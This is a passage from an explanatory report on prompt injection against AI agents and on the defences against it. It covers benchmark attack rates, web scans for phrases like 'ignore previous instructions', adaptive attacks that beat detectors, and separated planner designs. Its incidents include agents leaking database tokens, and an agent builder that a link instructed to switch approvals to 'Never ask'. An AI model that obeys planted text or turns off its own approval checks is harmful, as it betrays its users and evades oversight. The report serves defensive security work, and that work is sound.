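Resistance seems to have improved since the competition. In Dziemian and colleagues' reruns, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the difference may be because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

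Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. These comparisons show how the models have changed but not how many attacks still succeed. Fewer than 0.5% of the competition's attacks would probably succeed against the best models of late 2026, but attackers will write new ones for those models.

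The success rate of prompt injection can depend more on the agent's setting than on its model. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when the same model operated a screen. Even with Anthropic's safeguards on, the success rate in the screen setting reached 57.1% after 200 attempts. Platform owners therefore need figures for the kind of work their agents do, since a single score for the model could be far too optimistic.

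### Injected text on the public web

Two studies have looked for injections on ordinary websites using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In one, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 typical phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches, because many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Scans of other internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

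Site owners had placed about 81% of the injections in the archive on their own sites, often to confuse or detect the automated programs that collect web content. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Other injections were meant to make AI systems praise a business or stop using the page's text. About 70% of all injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

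Visitors had planted only 220 of the injections, in places such as forum comments. These 220 are the most relevant to agent platforms, where strangers can write text that other people's agents will read.

For its own study, *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Google searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge the purpose of each match, and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands to delete the files on a user's computer. Google considered these simple and unlikely to work, and saw little use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

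The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts behind this figure, so the rise could represent thousands of pages or a few dozen. Two dates are also too few to establish a trend, although Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

Criminal interest seems to have become more serious since then. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. An attack like this can earn money directly, so it may be worth running even if it rarely works.

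Both archive studies probably undercount injections, because they started from known phrases and would miss an attack in unusual words. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. The text behind SalesBleed would have been in a company's private sales records, where no web crawl could find it. The low numbers on public websites are therefore weak evidence of how much hostile text reaches agents through email, web forms and shared documents.

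## Which defences against prompt injection hold up under attack?

An agent that reads email, web forms and shared documents will eventually read hostile text, so its owner needs defences that work after the text arrives. Developers can train the model to give outside text less authority, add detectors for planted instructions, or build the agent so that outside text can't determine its actions. Attackers who adapted their methods to a defence have beaten most of the trained models and detectors that researchers tested. Designs that restrict the agent's actions have held up better, but agents built this way complete fewer tasks and can still act on false information.

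### Training models to rank instructions

The runtime marks each piece of text in the context window with its source, and instruction-ranking training teaches the model to act on those marks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) traces the method to OpenAI researchers in 2024. OpenAI currently ranks system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, then anything a tool returns.

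*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule as a process that starts with all possible responses and works down the ranking, keeping only those that satisfy each level's instructions. If a level's instructions would rule out every remaining response, the model should ignore them. Read literally, this rule would allow some injected instructions. An employee who asks for a summary of an email hasn't forbidden the agent to forward it, so a planted request to forward it conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction. The developer's instructions or the model's training must therefore also establish that tool results have no authority of their own.

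For each training exercise, the researchers wrote a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program to check whether a response obeyed it. An attacking model then wrote a conflicting lower-ranked message, tried it on the model in training and revised it. The model in training earned a reward for obeying the higher-ranking instruction. Some exercises contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing too much.

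Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, this way. Its resistance to a fixed set of injection attacks rose from 44% to 100%. They then paid people to attack it on the instruction-ranking exercises and let them revise their attempts. These testers broke 36.2% of the tasks on the original model and 11.7% on the trained one, after an average of 52 attempts per task. The trained model therefore didn't always follow the ranking, despite its perfect score on the fixed test. The 11.7% isn't an injection rate for agents, because the exercises differ from an agent's real work.

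OpenAI has since trained the attacker as well as the defender. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues rewarded one model for successful injections and others for resisting them and finishing their tasks, so each side faced stronger opponents as training continued. They used the resulting attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, it succeeded less than 4% of the time, and none of the attacks that people had written for that competition still worked.

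OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. On the hardest attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

### Detectors and filters

A detector is usually a small, separate model that classifies text as safe or suspicious. It can check an email before the agent's model reads it, or check the agent's response before it takes effect. Some filters remove suspicious passages and pass on the rest. Developers can add these tools without changing the agent's model, so they appeal to platforms that rent a model from another company.

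A detector has to classify text largely by how it looks, and planted text can look like an ordinary customer's request. A stricter detector blocks more ordinary messages.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, even when nobody was attacking.

Checking outputs can also help. When Guo and colleagues added a monitor to judge each of their trained model's responses, the share of tasks that human testers successfully attacked fell from 11.7% to 7.1%. The monitor was the same model with different instructions, so it was easy to build but probably missed some of the same attacks.

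### What happened when attackers adapted

An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted for a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences this way. The defences relied on special prompts, training, detectors or secret checks. For most of them, attackers' success rates had been reported as near zero. The researchers used automated attacks and a competition with more than 500 participants, and raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences.

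Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker, which learned only whether an attack had worked and had six rounds to improve each one. The table shows attack success rates from both studies. Ma and colleagues' figures are for agents running GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by how far to trust it | About 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
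| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | About 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| ProtectAI | Detects injections | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Removes injections from text | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
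| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to the user's task | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

The result depends heavily on how much the attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues also tested PIGuard, and their attack, which could see the detector's confidence score, succeeded 71% of the time. The two studies used different agents, so the gap between 28% and 71% can't be attributed entirely to attacker effort. Still, the 0% figure alone would give a badly misleading picture of this detector.

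Newer models resist prompt injection much better, but attackers can use newer models too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used 16 cooperating AI agents to attack each model. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios, and an attack counted as successful if the target model made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's task.

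| Target model | Scenarios resisted, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 each |

In these tests the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon. Argon resisted nearly every attack when the attackers ran on weaker Gemini models and had 150 tries. When the attackers also ran on Argon and had the same number of tries, it resisted 87 of 100. A model's resistance can therefore decline after release without any change to the model, because attackers can switch to a stronger one.

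These conditions are harsh because Google switched off the defences it normally runs around its models, and because the target actions were mostly harmless, so a model's training against dangerous acts offered little protection. Each figure also covers hundreds of tries, so it isn't directly comparable with the per-attempt rates from the Gray Swan competition.

### Why fixed benchmarks overstate protection

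Researchers have tested many published defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces that pairs ordinary tasks with planted attacks. Because the standard attacks are public, a developer can train a detector on similar text. The detector may then learn the typical wording of these attacks rather than how to recognise a hijacking attempt, in which case an attacker can get past it by rewording the attack.

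A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the defence. Ma and colleagues found that the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so any detector placed in front of that model would appear to stop almost every attack.

Even attacks by skilled people become dated. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models, but they also found new attacks that beat Gemini 4 Argon in a third of their scenarios. Saved attacks are useful for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned, but they can't show how well a model will resist an attacker who is developing new ones against it.

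Adaptive tests can show that a defence fails, but a defence that passes may only have faced weak attackers. In one set of scenarios, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively succeeded in every scenario. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and found that few defences had been tested adaptively. Most published protection figures are therefore probably too high.

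### Keeping the planner away from the email

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke prevented untrusted text from reaching the model that chooses the agent's actions. In 2023, Willison proposed using one model to choose the actions and another to read untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a design called CaMeL in 2025.

Suppose a bookshop employee asks the assistant to find the latest email from the shop's accountant, Mia, and send her the file she asks for. Mia's email asks for `march-invoices.pdf`. A stranger's note, forwarded below her message, contains a planted instruction to email the customer list to an outside address.

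A plain agent fetches the email, and the whole text enters the context window of the model that decides what to do next. The model may attach the invoices and reply to Mia, or it may follow the note and send the customer list to the stranger. The employee gave an honest instruction and the agent has permission to send email, so only the model's judgment can prevent the theft.

CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor to the design, explains how they work together. The planning model receives the employee's request but not the email. It writes the whole plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Simplified, the plan looks like this:

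```python
email = latest_email(sender="mia@accounts.example")
name = ask_reader("Which file does this email ask for?", email)
file = open_file(name)
send_email(to="mia@accounts.example", attachment=file)
```

The interpreter runs the plan one line at a time. On the second line, it passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. The interpreter stores that answer under `name` without showing it to the planning model.

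The planted note can make the reading model return anything, but the interpreter treats the answer as a file name. The plan contains one command to send email, and the planning model fixed its recipient before either model received the message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, concludes that an injection can't add a tool call to the plan.

### Labels and the policy check

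The note can still make the reading model return `customers.csv`, and the plan would then send the customer list to Mia. An attacker who had broken into her mailbox could read it there. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. When the interpreter computes a new value from older ones, it carries their labels over.

In this example, `name` is labelled as coming from an email, and the customer list is labelled as readable only by the shop's staff. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

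*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two useful policies. The first allows a call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. The call in this example meets that condition because the employee asked the assistant to send a file. The second policy allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. Mia isn't on the shop's staff, so the interpreter refuses to send her the customer list. It allows the March invoices because the shop has listed her as a reader of its invoices.

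The result depends on what the attacker wants:

| Aim of the planted text | Plain agent | Separate models | Separate models and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the customer list to a stranger | Can succeed | Fails | Fails |
| Send the customer list to Mia | Can succeed | Can succeed | Fails |
| Send Mia the wrong invoices | Can succeed | Can succeed | Can succeed |

The last attack works because Mia is allowed to read all the invoices, so the labels don't cause the interpreter to block it. A stricter policy could block any file whose name came from an email, but it would also block Mia's honest request. The design limits what the agent can do and where data can go, but it can't verify whether the reading model's answer is true.

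### When false data chooses the path

False answers do more damage when a plan has several paths. Suppose the plan is to send the whole invoice folder if the email is urgent, and otherwise only the file Mia named. Both options come from the planning model, so both appear trustworthy. But the email determines which one the interpreter carries out, and a stranger can write that the matter is urgent.

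Labels that follow only data miss the influence untrusted data can have on which path a plan takes, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* concludes that they aren't enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values affected by the choice of path. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which untrusted data keeps the plan from taking a path, and CaMeL adds no label because the path wasn't taken. The paper concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft, offers a sound guarantee for every program an agent might write.

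In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues demonstrated the problem on agents that operate a screen. Their design prevented planted text from adding actions, but an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could still make the agent click through to an attacker's website, because closing cookie notices was already part of the plan. Comparing the screen with the page's code, and asking a second model to confirm what was on the screen, didn't reliably stop these attacks. Policies are also harder to write for these agents, since a click at a given position might close a notice or approve a payment.

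### How separated designs did in tests

The evidence from attacks is encouraging but limited. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL and a newer design, ELBA, resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workplace, even with no policies switched on. Those attacks were fixed, but Ma and colleagues included CaMeL in their adaptive tests of ten defences and found it the most effective overall.

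The main reason to trust these designs is how they work, and that reason holds only if the interpreter has no bugs and the policies are correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even a restricted form of Python has features that make a plan hard to check in advance. CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so it may stop a task after some steps have already taken effect. CaMeLoT adds checks before the plan runs.

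Less strict designs also did fairly well. Progent limits the agent to tool calls that fit a policy based on the user's request. Its developers reported that adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Ma and colleagues' own attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 7.7% of the time with Progent and 52.4% with no defence.

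### What separation costs

If the employee had instead told the assistant to do whatever Mia asks in her email, the planning model couldn't have written a plan, because the steps would be in an email it isn't allowed to read. Letting it read the email would make the task possible, but then the planted note could influence the plan.

Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to outside text. Some specify everything, such as a request to change an address to one the user provides. Others name the action but leave a detail to be looked up, as in the file example. The most open requests let outside text determine the action itself. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on the most open requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two kinds. Separated designs also perform worst on the most open requests.

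Of the ten defences, CaMeL reduced task completion the most on four of the five models in the study. DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent lowered completion by at most seven percentage points. If CaMeL's losses are too large for a platform, a looser limit on tool calls may still give useful protection.

The losses are larger for agents that operate a screen, because the planning model has to anticipate windows and notices it can't see. Foerster and colleagues tried their design on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed as an ordinary agent. Their design completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts, though the second figure assumes that someone could pick out the successful attempt. Better planning models completed more tasks, so the models of late 2026 would probably narrow this gap.

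Token use depends on how often the planning model runs. The CaMeL version, which plans once, used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES version, which plans one step at a time with the tools' output hidden, used 29.6 times as many.

Labels can also spread until they are useless. If a model reads ten documents and writes one answer, a cautious system has to give the answer the labels of all ten, even if the answer drew on only one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Eventually nearly everything counts as both untrusted and secret, and the policies block ordinary work.

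*Sightline* (2026) tries to solve this by estimating which inputs contributed to a tool call and dropping the labels of the rest. With a FIDES-style policy, it blocked all 34 attack calls, though by the rule of three that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 9%. The estimates can also be wrong, so developers give up some of the certainty that led them to use labels. Tracking every value exactly avoids the problem but slows the agent considerably, as *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

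When agents pass messages to one another, the labels have to be passed along too. Otherwise, one agent could read a stranger's text from a database and pass it to a second agent as a trusted answer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents for this reason.

### Is a well-trained model good enough?

People who favour defending the model itself can point to rapid progress. In OpenAI's test against GPT-Red, attacks succeeded less often with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. Training also leaves the agent free to take on open-ended requests, which many users want most. Guo and colleagues found that several simple safeguards around a model, such as repeating its instructions, lost much of their value once the model was well trained, and some made it less secure and less capable. For an assistant that summarises public web pages and can't send anything, a rare successful injection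 may do little harm.

People who want guarantees outside the model reply that a low average attack success rate is little reassurance when an attacker can keep trying. Gemini 4 Argon resisted almost every attack until Kurakin and colleagues used a stronger attacker. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does, because one attack template worked so widely in the Gray Swan competition. Several of that paper's authors work for the laboratories, though that doesn't make it a statement of company policy.

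The laboratories' published positions differ less than this dispute suggests. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers and defenders, but Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They note that their tests leave out the safeguards around the model, and so overstate what real attackers would achieve. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that effective defences probably shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone. Anthropic also adds safeguards around the models in its own products.

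The stronger evidence favours controls outside the model where one successful attack would do serious damage. A fixed plan rules out particular actions, which no training result so far has done. But the separated designs have faced far fewer adaptive attacks than the models have, and their guarantees don't cover false data. An attacker can still mislead the model that reads the data, so better training would make these designs safer too.

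For the bookshop, this means using a fixed plan and a policy check for routine jobs that involve customer data or payments. No current design offers the same guarantee for an agent that handles whatever arrives in the employee's inbox. Its defence depends mainly on its model's training, and the limits on its access determine how much damage a successful attack can do.

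## What should an agent be allowed to do, and where should its code run?

Training can't rule out hijacking, so an agent's owner should decide beforehand how much damage a hijacked agent could do. The damage depends on whose authority the agent uses and what its code can access.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with wide authority that someone with little authority tricks into acting for them. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save output there under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it never checked on whose behalf it was writing.

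In 2025, the security company General Analysis showed how the same thing could happen to an AI agent at a support desk. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a Supabase database that held customers' support tickets and a private table of access tokens for other services. A developer used the coding agent Cursor with Supabase's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that provides them. Supabase's server ran its queries as `service_role`, the database role that skips row-level security (RLS).

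The attacker opened a ticket with instructions for the coding agent to copy the tokens into the same ticket. When the developer later asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent read the message, fetched the tokens and posted them as a reply, which the attacker could read as any customer can read replies to their own ticket.

A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News that a few weeks earlier the company had started wrapping query results in a warning to the model not to follow instructions inside them, and had updated its documentation to encourage read-only access. The engineer said the published attacks no longer worked, but that the changes only lowered the risk.

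By September, Supabase was more critical of its own approach. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) concedes that its guardrails did not eliminate the problem, and tells developers never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live database of real customers' data). It adds that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

Supabase also denies that MCP bypasses RLS. It says the policies remain fully enforced and that the server in the demonstration had higher privileges. This is accurate in that MCP added no new way around the policies, but they protected nothing from an agent running as `service_role`.

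A test database with invented customers solves the problem for someone who is still building a site, though Supabase acknowledges that vibe coders often have only a live database. A test database also can't help the bookshop's order agent, which must see real orders to be useful.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

In the support-desk case, the agent could read private data, read text written by an attacker, and send data back to that attacker. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and it follows that no agent should have all three abilities. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, widens the third to include making changes, since an agent that can delete orders can do damage without sending anything. Meta allows all three only under supervision by a person or another reliable check.

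Many ordinary jobs seem to need all three. Suppose the bookshop's agent answers customers' emails about their orders. The Frontier Model Forum, which thinks the rule may suit riskier uses, suggests accepting email only from trusted senders, but this agent has to accept email from any customer. The Forum's other suggestions, narrower access and approved recipients, work better here. The software around the model can match the sender to a customer account, open only that customer's orders and send the reply only to the address on file. If Ben's email contains planted instructions, the agent can then reveal only Ben's orders, and only to Ben. Each email needs a fresh session, because otherwise details from Ana's email would still be in the agent's context window when it reads Ben's.

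Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to connect the shop's website to a delivery company by following an online guide. The agent has the shop's code and keys, reads a stranger's web page and uses the internet. Willison cites such an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The security company PromptArmor hid text in a tiny font in a web guide, which led the agent to collect credentials and code from the developer's workspace and send them out through its browser.

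The developer can prevent this by downloading the guide first, then running the agent without live keys or a network connection. The agent then can't send anything out, but it also can't install a package it turns out to need or test the link to the delivery company. A planted instruction could still lead the agent to add code that leaks data later, when the website runs on a server with full internet access, so someone has to review the change before release.

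In both jobs, the owner limited one of the abilities enough to make the combination tolerable. The rule is therefore more useful for judging how much of each ability a job needs than as a yes-or-no test. The owner should also repeat the check whenever someone adds a tool, because a new tool can make a safe set-up unsafe. According to Willison, most attacks of this kind rely on users combining several MCP servers.

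### What each control would have changed

The support-ticket attack is a good test of the usual controls because each of its steps is known. The effects in this table follow from those steps.

| Control | Effect on the attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Credential for the ticket tables only | Stops it, because the key can't open the tokens table | Someone has to work out what each task needs |
| Read-only database access | Keeps the tokens out of the ticket, unless another tool can send them | The agent can't post replies |
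| Approval of every tool call | Stops it if the developer reads the query | Interruptions, and eventually careless approval |
| Sandbox for the agent's code | None, because the agent used a permitted tool | Set-up work, and missing files or programs |
| Allowlist of network destinations | None, because the tokens left through the database | The agent can't reach useful sites that aren't listed |

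The last two controls do not protect the support desk, but they are essential for an agent that runs its own code. An owner who picks controls from a general checklist could easily install both and still leave the support desk open to attack.

### Credentials for one user and one task

*Why LLM Authorization is Hard*, by Oso, which sells authorization software, distinguishes between potential and effective permissions. An agent that does many jobs may need broad potential permissions, but its effective permissions during any one job should be only those of the user it is working for. If a bookshop employee can look up orders but not salaries, an agent working for that employee can't open the salaries table either, even if it reads an email containing instructions to do so.

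This might not have been enough at the support desk, because the user was a developer who could probably open the tokens table anyway. The credential has to match the task as well as the person. For a request to list the latest tickets, the platform could issue a key that is tied to the developer, gives read-only access to the ticket tables and expires after ten minutes. Such a key would also be less useful to a thief than Moltbook's tokens, which worked until someone replaced them.

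A hijacked agent can still misuse a short-lived key before it expires. The main drawback of short-lived keys is that they complicate recurring work. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. Either the user renews the agent's access each morning, which removes much of the benefit, or a program renews it automatically. That program then needs permanent authority of its own, and attackers may target it instead.

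Roles are too coarse for rules like these. A "support staff" role gives the same access for every customer and every task, whereas attribute-based access control looks at facts about the particular request. For the bookshop's email job, the rule could be:

```
allow reading an order if
    task.type = "answer customer email"
    and order.customer = task.customer
```

The value of `task.customer` must come from the software that matched the sender to an account, because planted text can change it if the model fills it in. The rule also depends on accurate records, since an order filed under the wrong customer can be seen by the wrong person. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* describes a policy check that blocked a replay of the support-ticket attack. This shows that such a rule can work, but not how well a full set of rules would cover a real support desk.

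A commenter in the Hacker News discussion proposed a stricter principle. Whenever an agent reads a user's text, it should keep only the permissions it shares with that user. After reading Ben's ticket, the agent could open only what Ben can open. After reading tickets from both Ana and Ben, it could open almost nothing, so a request to summarise the week's complaints would need a separate session for each customer. The commenter thought the principle was right but expected it to be extremely hard to apply.

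Limits on individual tools take less work to set up. Supabase's MCP server has a read-only mode, can restrict an agent to one project and lets the owner switch off groups of tools. According to RK's *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (2026), many agents lack even these limits because broad keys are the quickest way to get a demonstration working, and they often stay in place afterwards. Owners can also cap how many times a tool can act in an hour. A cap of 20 emails would stop a hijacked agent from spamming every customer, but it wouldn't stop a single email with the whole customer list attached, so the email tool also needs a rule about attachments.

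### Human approval

Coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code can ask the user to approve each tool call. Supabase recommends leaving this on, but warns that users will tire of it. If an employee gets 100 requests every working day and the agent is hijacked once a year, the employee would see about 25,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, and few people would still be reading closely by then. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that approval prompts can create an illusion of oversight.

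RK suggests setting the threshold by how much damage an action could do, not by how confident the model sounds. The bookshop could let its agent look up orders freely but have it ask a person before it pays a large refund or writes to a new address. The employee might read the requests if there were three a day instead of 100. The agent can still do many small harmful things without asking, so actions that don't need approval should have limits too.

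Supabase warns that part of a command can be off-screen when the user is asked to approve it. The approval window should show the recipient, attachment and amount from the tool call, not from a summary by the model, because a hijacked model could write a false summary.

### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A coding agent runs programs that nobody has read, so it needs a sandbox where a bad program can do little harm. A good sandbox contains the files for one task, holds no credentials for anything else, and is deleted when the task ends. The operating system has to enforce the sandbox's boundary, because a folder that the agent is only supposed to stay inside offers little protection. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that OpenClaw resisted an average of only 17% of attempts to lead it outside such a folder.

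If code in the sandbox can contact any server, it can still send out whatever it can read. The usual defence is to allow connections only to listed destinations, such as the site the agent installs packages from. Code can still send data out through any listed site that accepts uploads or messages, and the owner has to update the list as the agent's jobs change.

For agents that browse the web, the Frontier Model Forum describes a looser control that prevents them from automatically fetching any address that isn't already in a public index. Attacks like SalesBleed put stolen details, such as a customer's name, into a web address, and that newly created address won't be in the index. The agent can still visit ordinary public pages, but it may fail to open a legitimate private link, such as a parcel-tracking page.

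### One runtime for every chatbot

Platform owners often rely on another company to provide the sandbox. Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building customer-service chatbots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) describes how someone with permission to edit one chatbot could have taken over others in the same project, the unit Google uses to group a customer's resources.

Developers can add blocks of Python code to a chatbot's conversation plan, which Google calls a playbook, so anyone who could edit the playbook could also run code. Google ran this code for all the chatbots in a project in a single shared environment. The code could overwrite the environment's files, including the program that ran everyone else's blocks. An attacker who replaced that program could read customers' conversations and insert messages, such as a request to log in again. The attacker could then restore the original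 block, and neither the console nor the logs would show what had happened.

The environment could also connect to any server on the internet. Some Google customers use a feature that keeps data inside a fixed perimeter, but this code ran outside it. The code could also obtain an access token for one of Google's own accounts, though that account had few privileges. A separate environment for each chatbot would have limited the attacker to the chatbot they could already edit. Customers couldn't separate the environments themselves because Google managed them.

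An attacker needed only an account with a permission that probably looked minor, and didn't need prompt injection. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June. Varonis knows of no real attacks before the patch, but a careful attacker might have left no evidence because the logs contained so little.

Other Dialogflow flaws turned control of one agent into wider access. Tenable's *TRA-2025-48* describes a confused deputy. Some tools ran under Dialogflow's own identity, which had broad permissions across Google's cloud, so someone who could edit a tool could start programs they had no permission to start. NVD's *CVE-2025-12952*, from the US vulnerability database, describes a similar route through webhooks, which are an agent's calls to other web services. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4764*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, covers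 a missing authorization check that could let a user take over a project by importing a malicious playbook. Google patched the flaw in March 2026.

### An agent built from a link

OpenAI's Workspace Agents connect to a company's email, files and chat. Users describe the agent they want, and a builder configures it. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger* describes how an attacker could have used this builder to plant their own agent inside a company. Zenity Labs belongs to the company that found SalesBleed.

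A link to the builder could contain instructions, and the builder carried them out as soon as the page opened. The attack took one click from a victim who was logged in, had access to the builder and had previously connected at least one service, such as Outlook. In the researchers' test, the builder created an agent, connected it to the victim's accounts, published it and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent looked for emails from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and sent back the results. Even the preview ran the agent on the victim's real accounts.

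By default, the agent would have asked the victim before sending email. The instructions in the link told the builder to change that setting to "Never ask", and it did. Anyone who could instruct the builder could therefore switch off the control meant to catch bad instructions. The OpenClaw advisory about an outdated list of protected settings describes much the same mistake. A platform can avoid it by letting only a person change approval settings, on a page that the model can't operate, though setting up an agent then takes a few more clicks.

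Long-lived access made the attack worse, because the victim's earlier consent to connect Outlook also covered an agent the victim had never seen. A consent screen for each new agent would have given the victim a chance to notice. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June 2026, four days after Zenity Labs reported it.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools in the attack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, a fake employer approached one of those colleagues,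 who was looking for a new job, and after several interviews sent a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used the colleague's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had taken more than 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets, then moved on to other currencies.

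Binance found that the tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others. Constantin doesn't explain what the tool could do or how the attackers used it. They may have planted text for it to read, or typed requests as the employee. If the tool had more access to the developers' systems than the employee did, it was a confused deputy, and limiting it to the employee's permissions could have blocked that step. If the employee already had the same access, the tool may only have saved the attackers time.

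Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. That seems right, so better control of the tool might have delayed the theft but not prevented it. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. Credentials that expire within an hour would be harder to use nine days after a break-in, but an attacker who still controls a developer's computer can often obtain new ones. A cap on how much money can leave the wallets in a few minutes would apply no matter who held the credentials, though it would also delay some large withdrawals by honest customers.

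## What do penetration tests of agent platforms find?

Penetration testers try to break into a platform, with the owner's permission, to check whether sandboxes and approval rules that look sound in design also work on the running system. On agent platforms, they have mostly found familiar faults, such as commands that do more than the developers expected and containers that have too much access. Outsiders can exploit these faults in a new way, by planting text for the agent to read.

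### How a test runs

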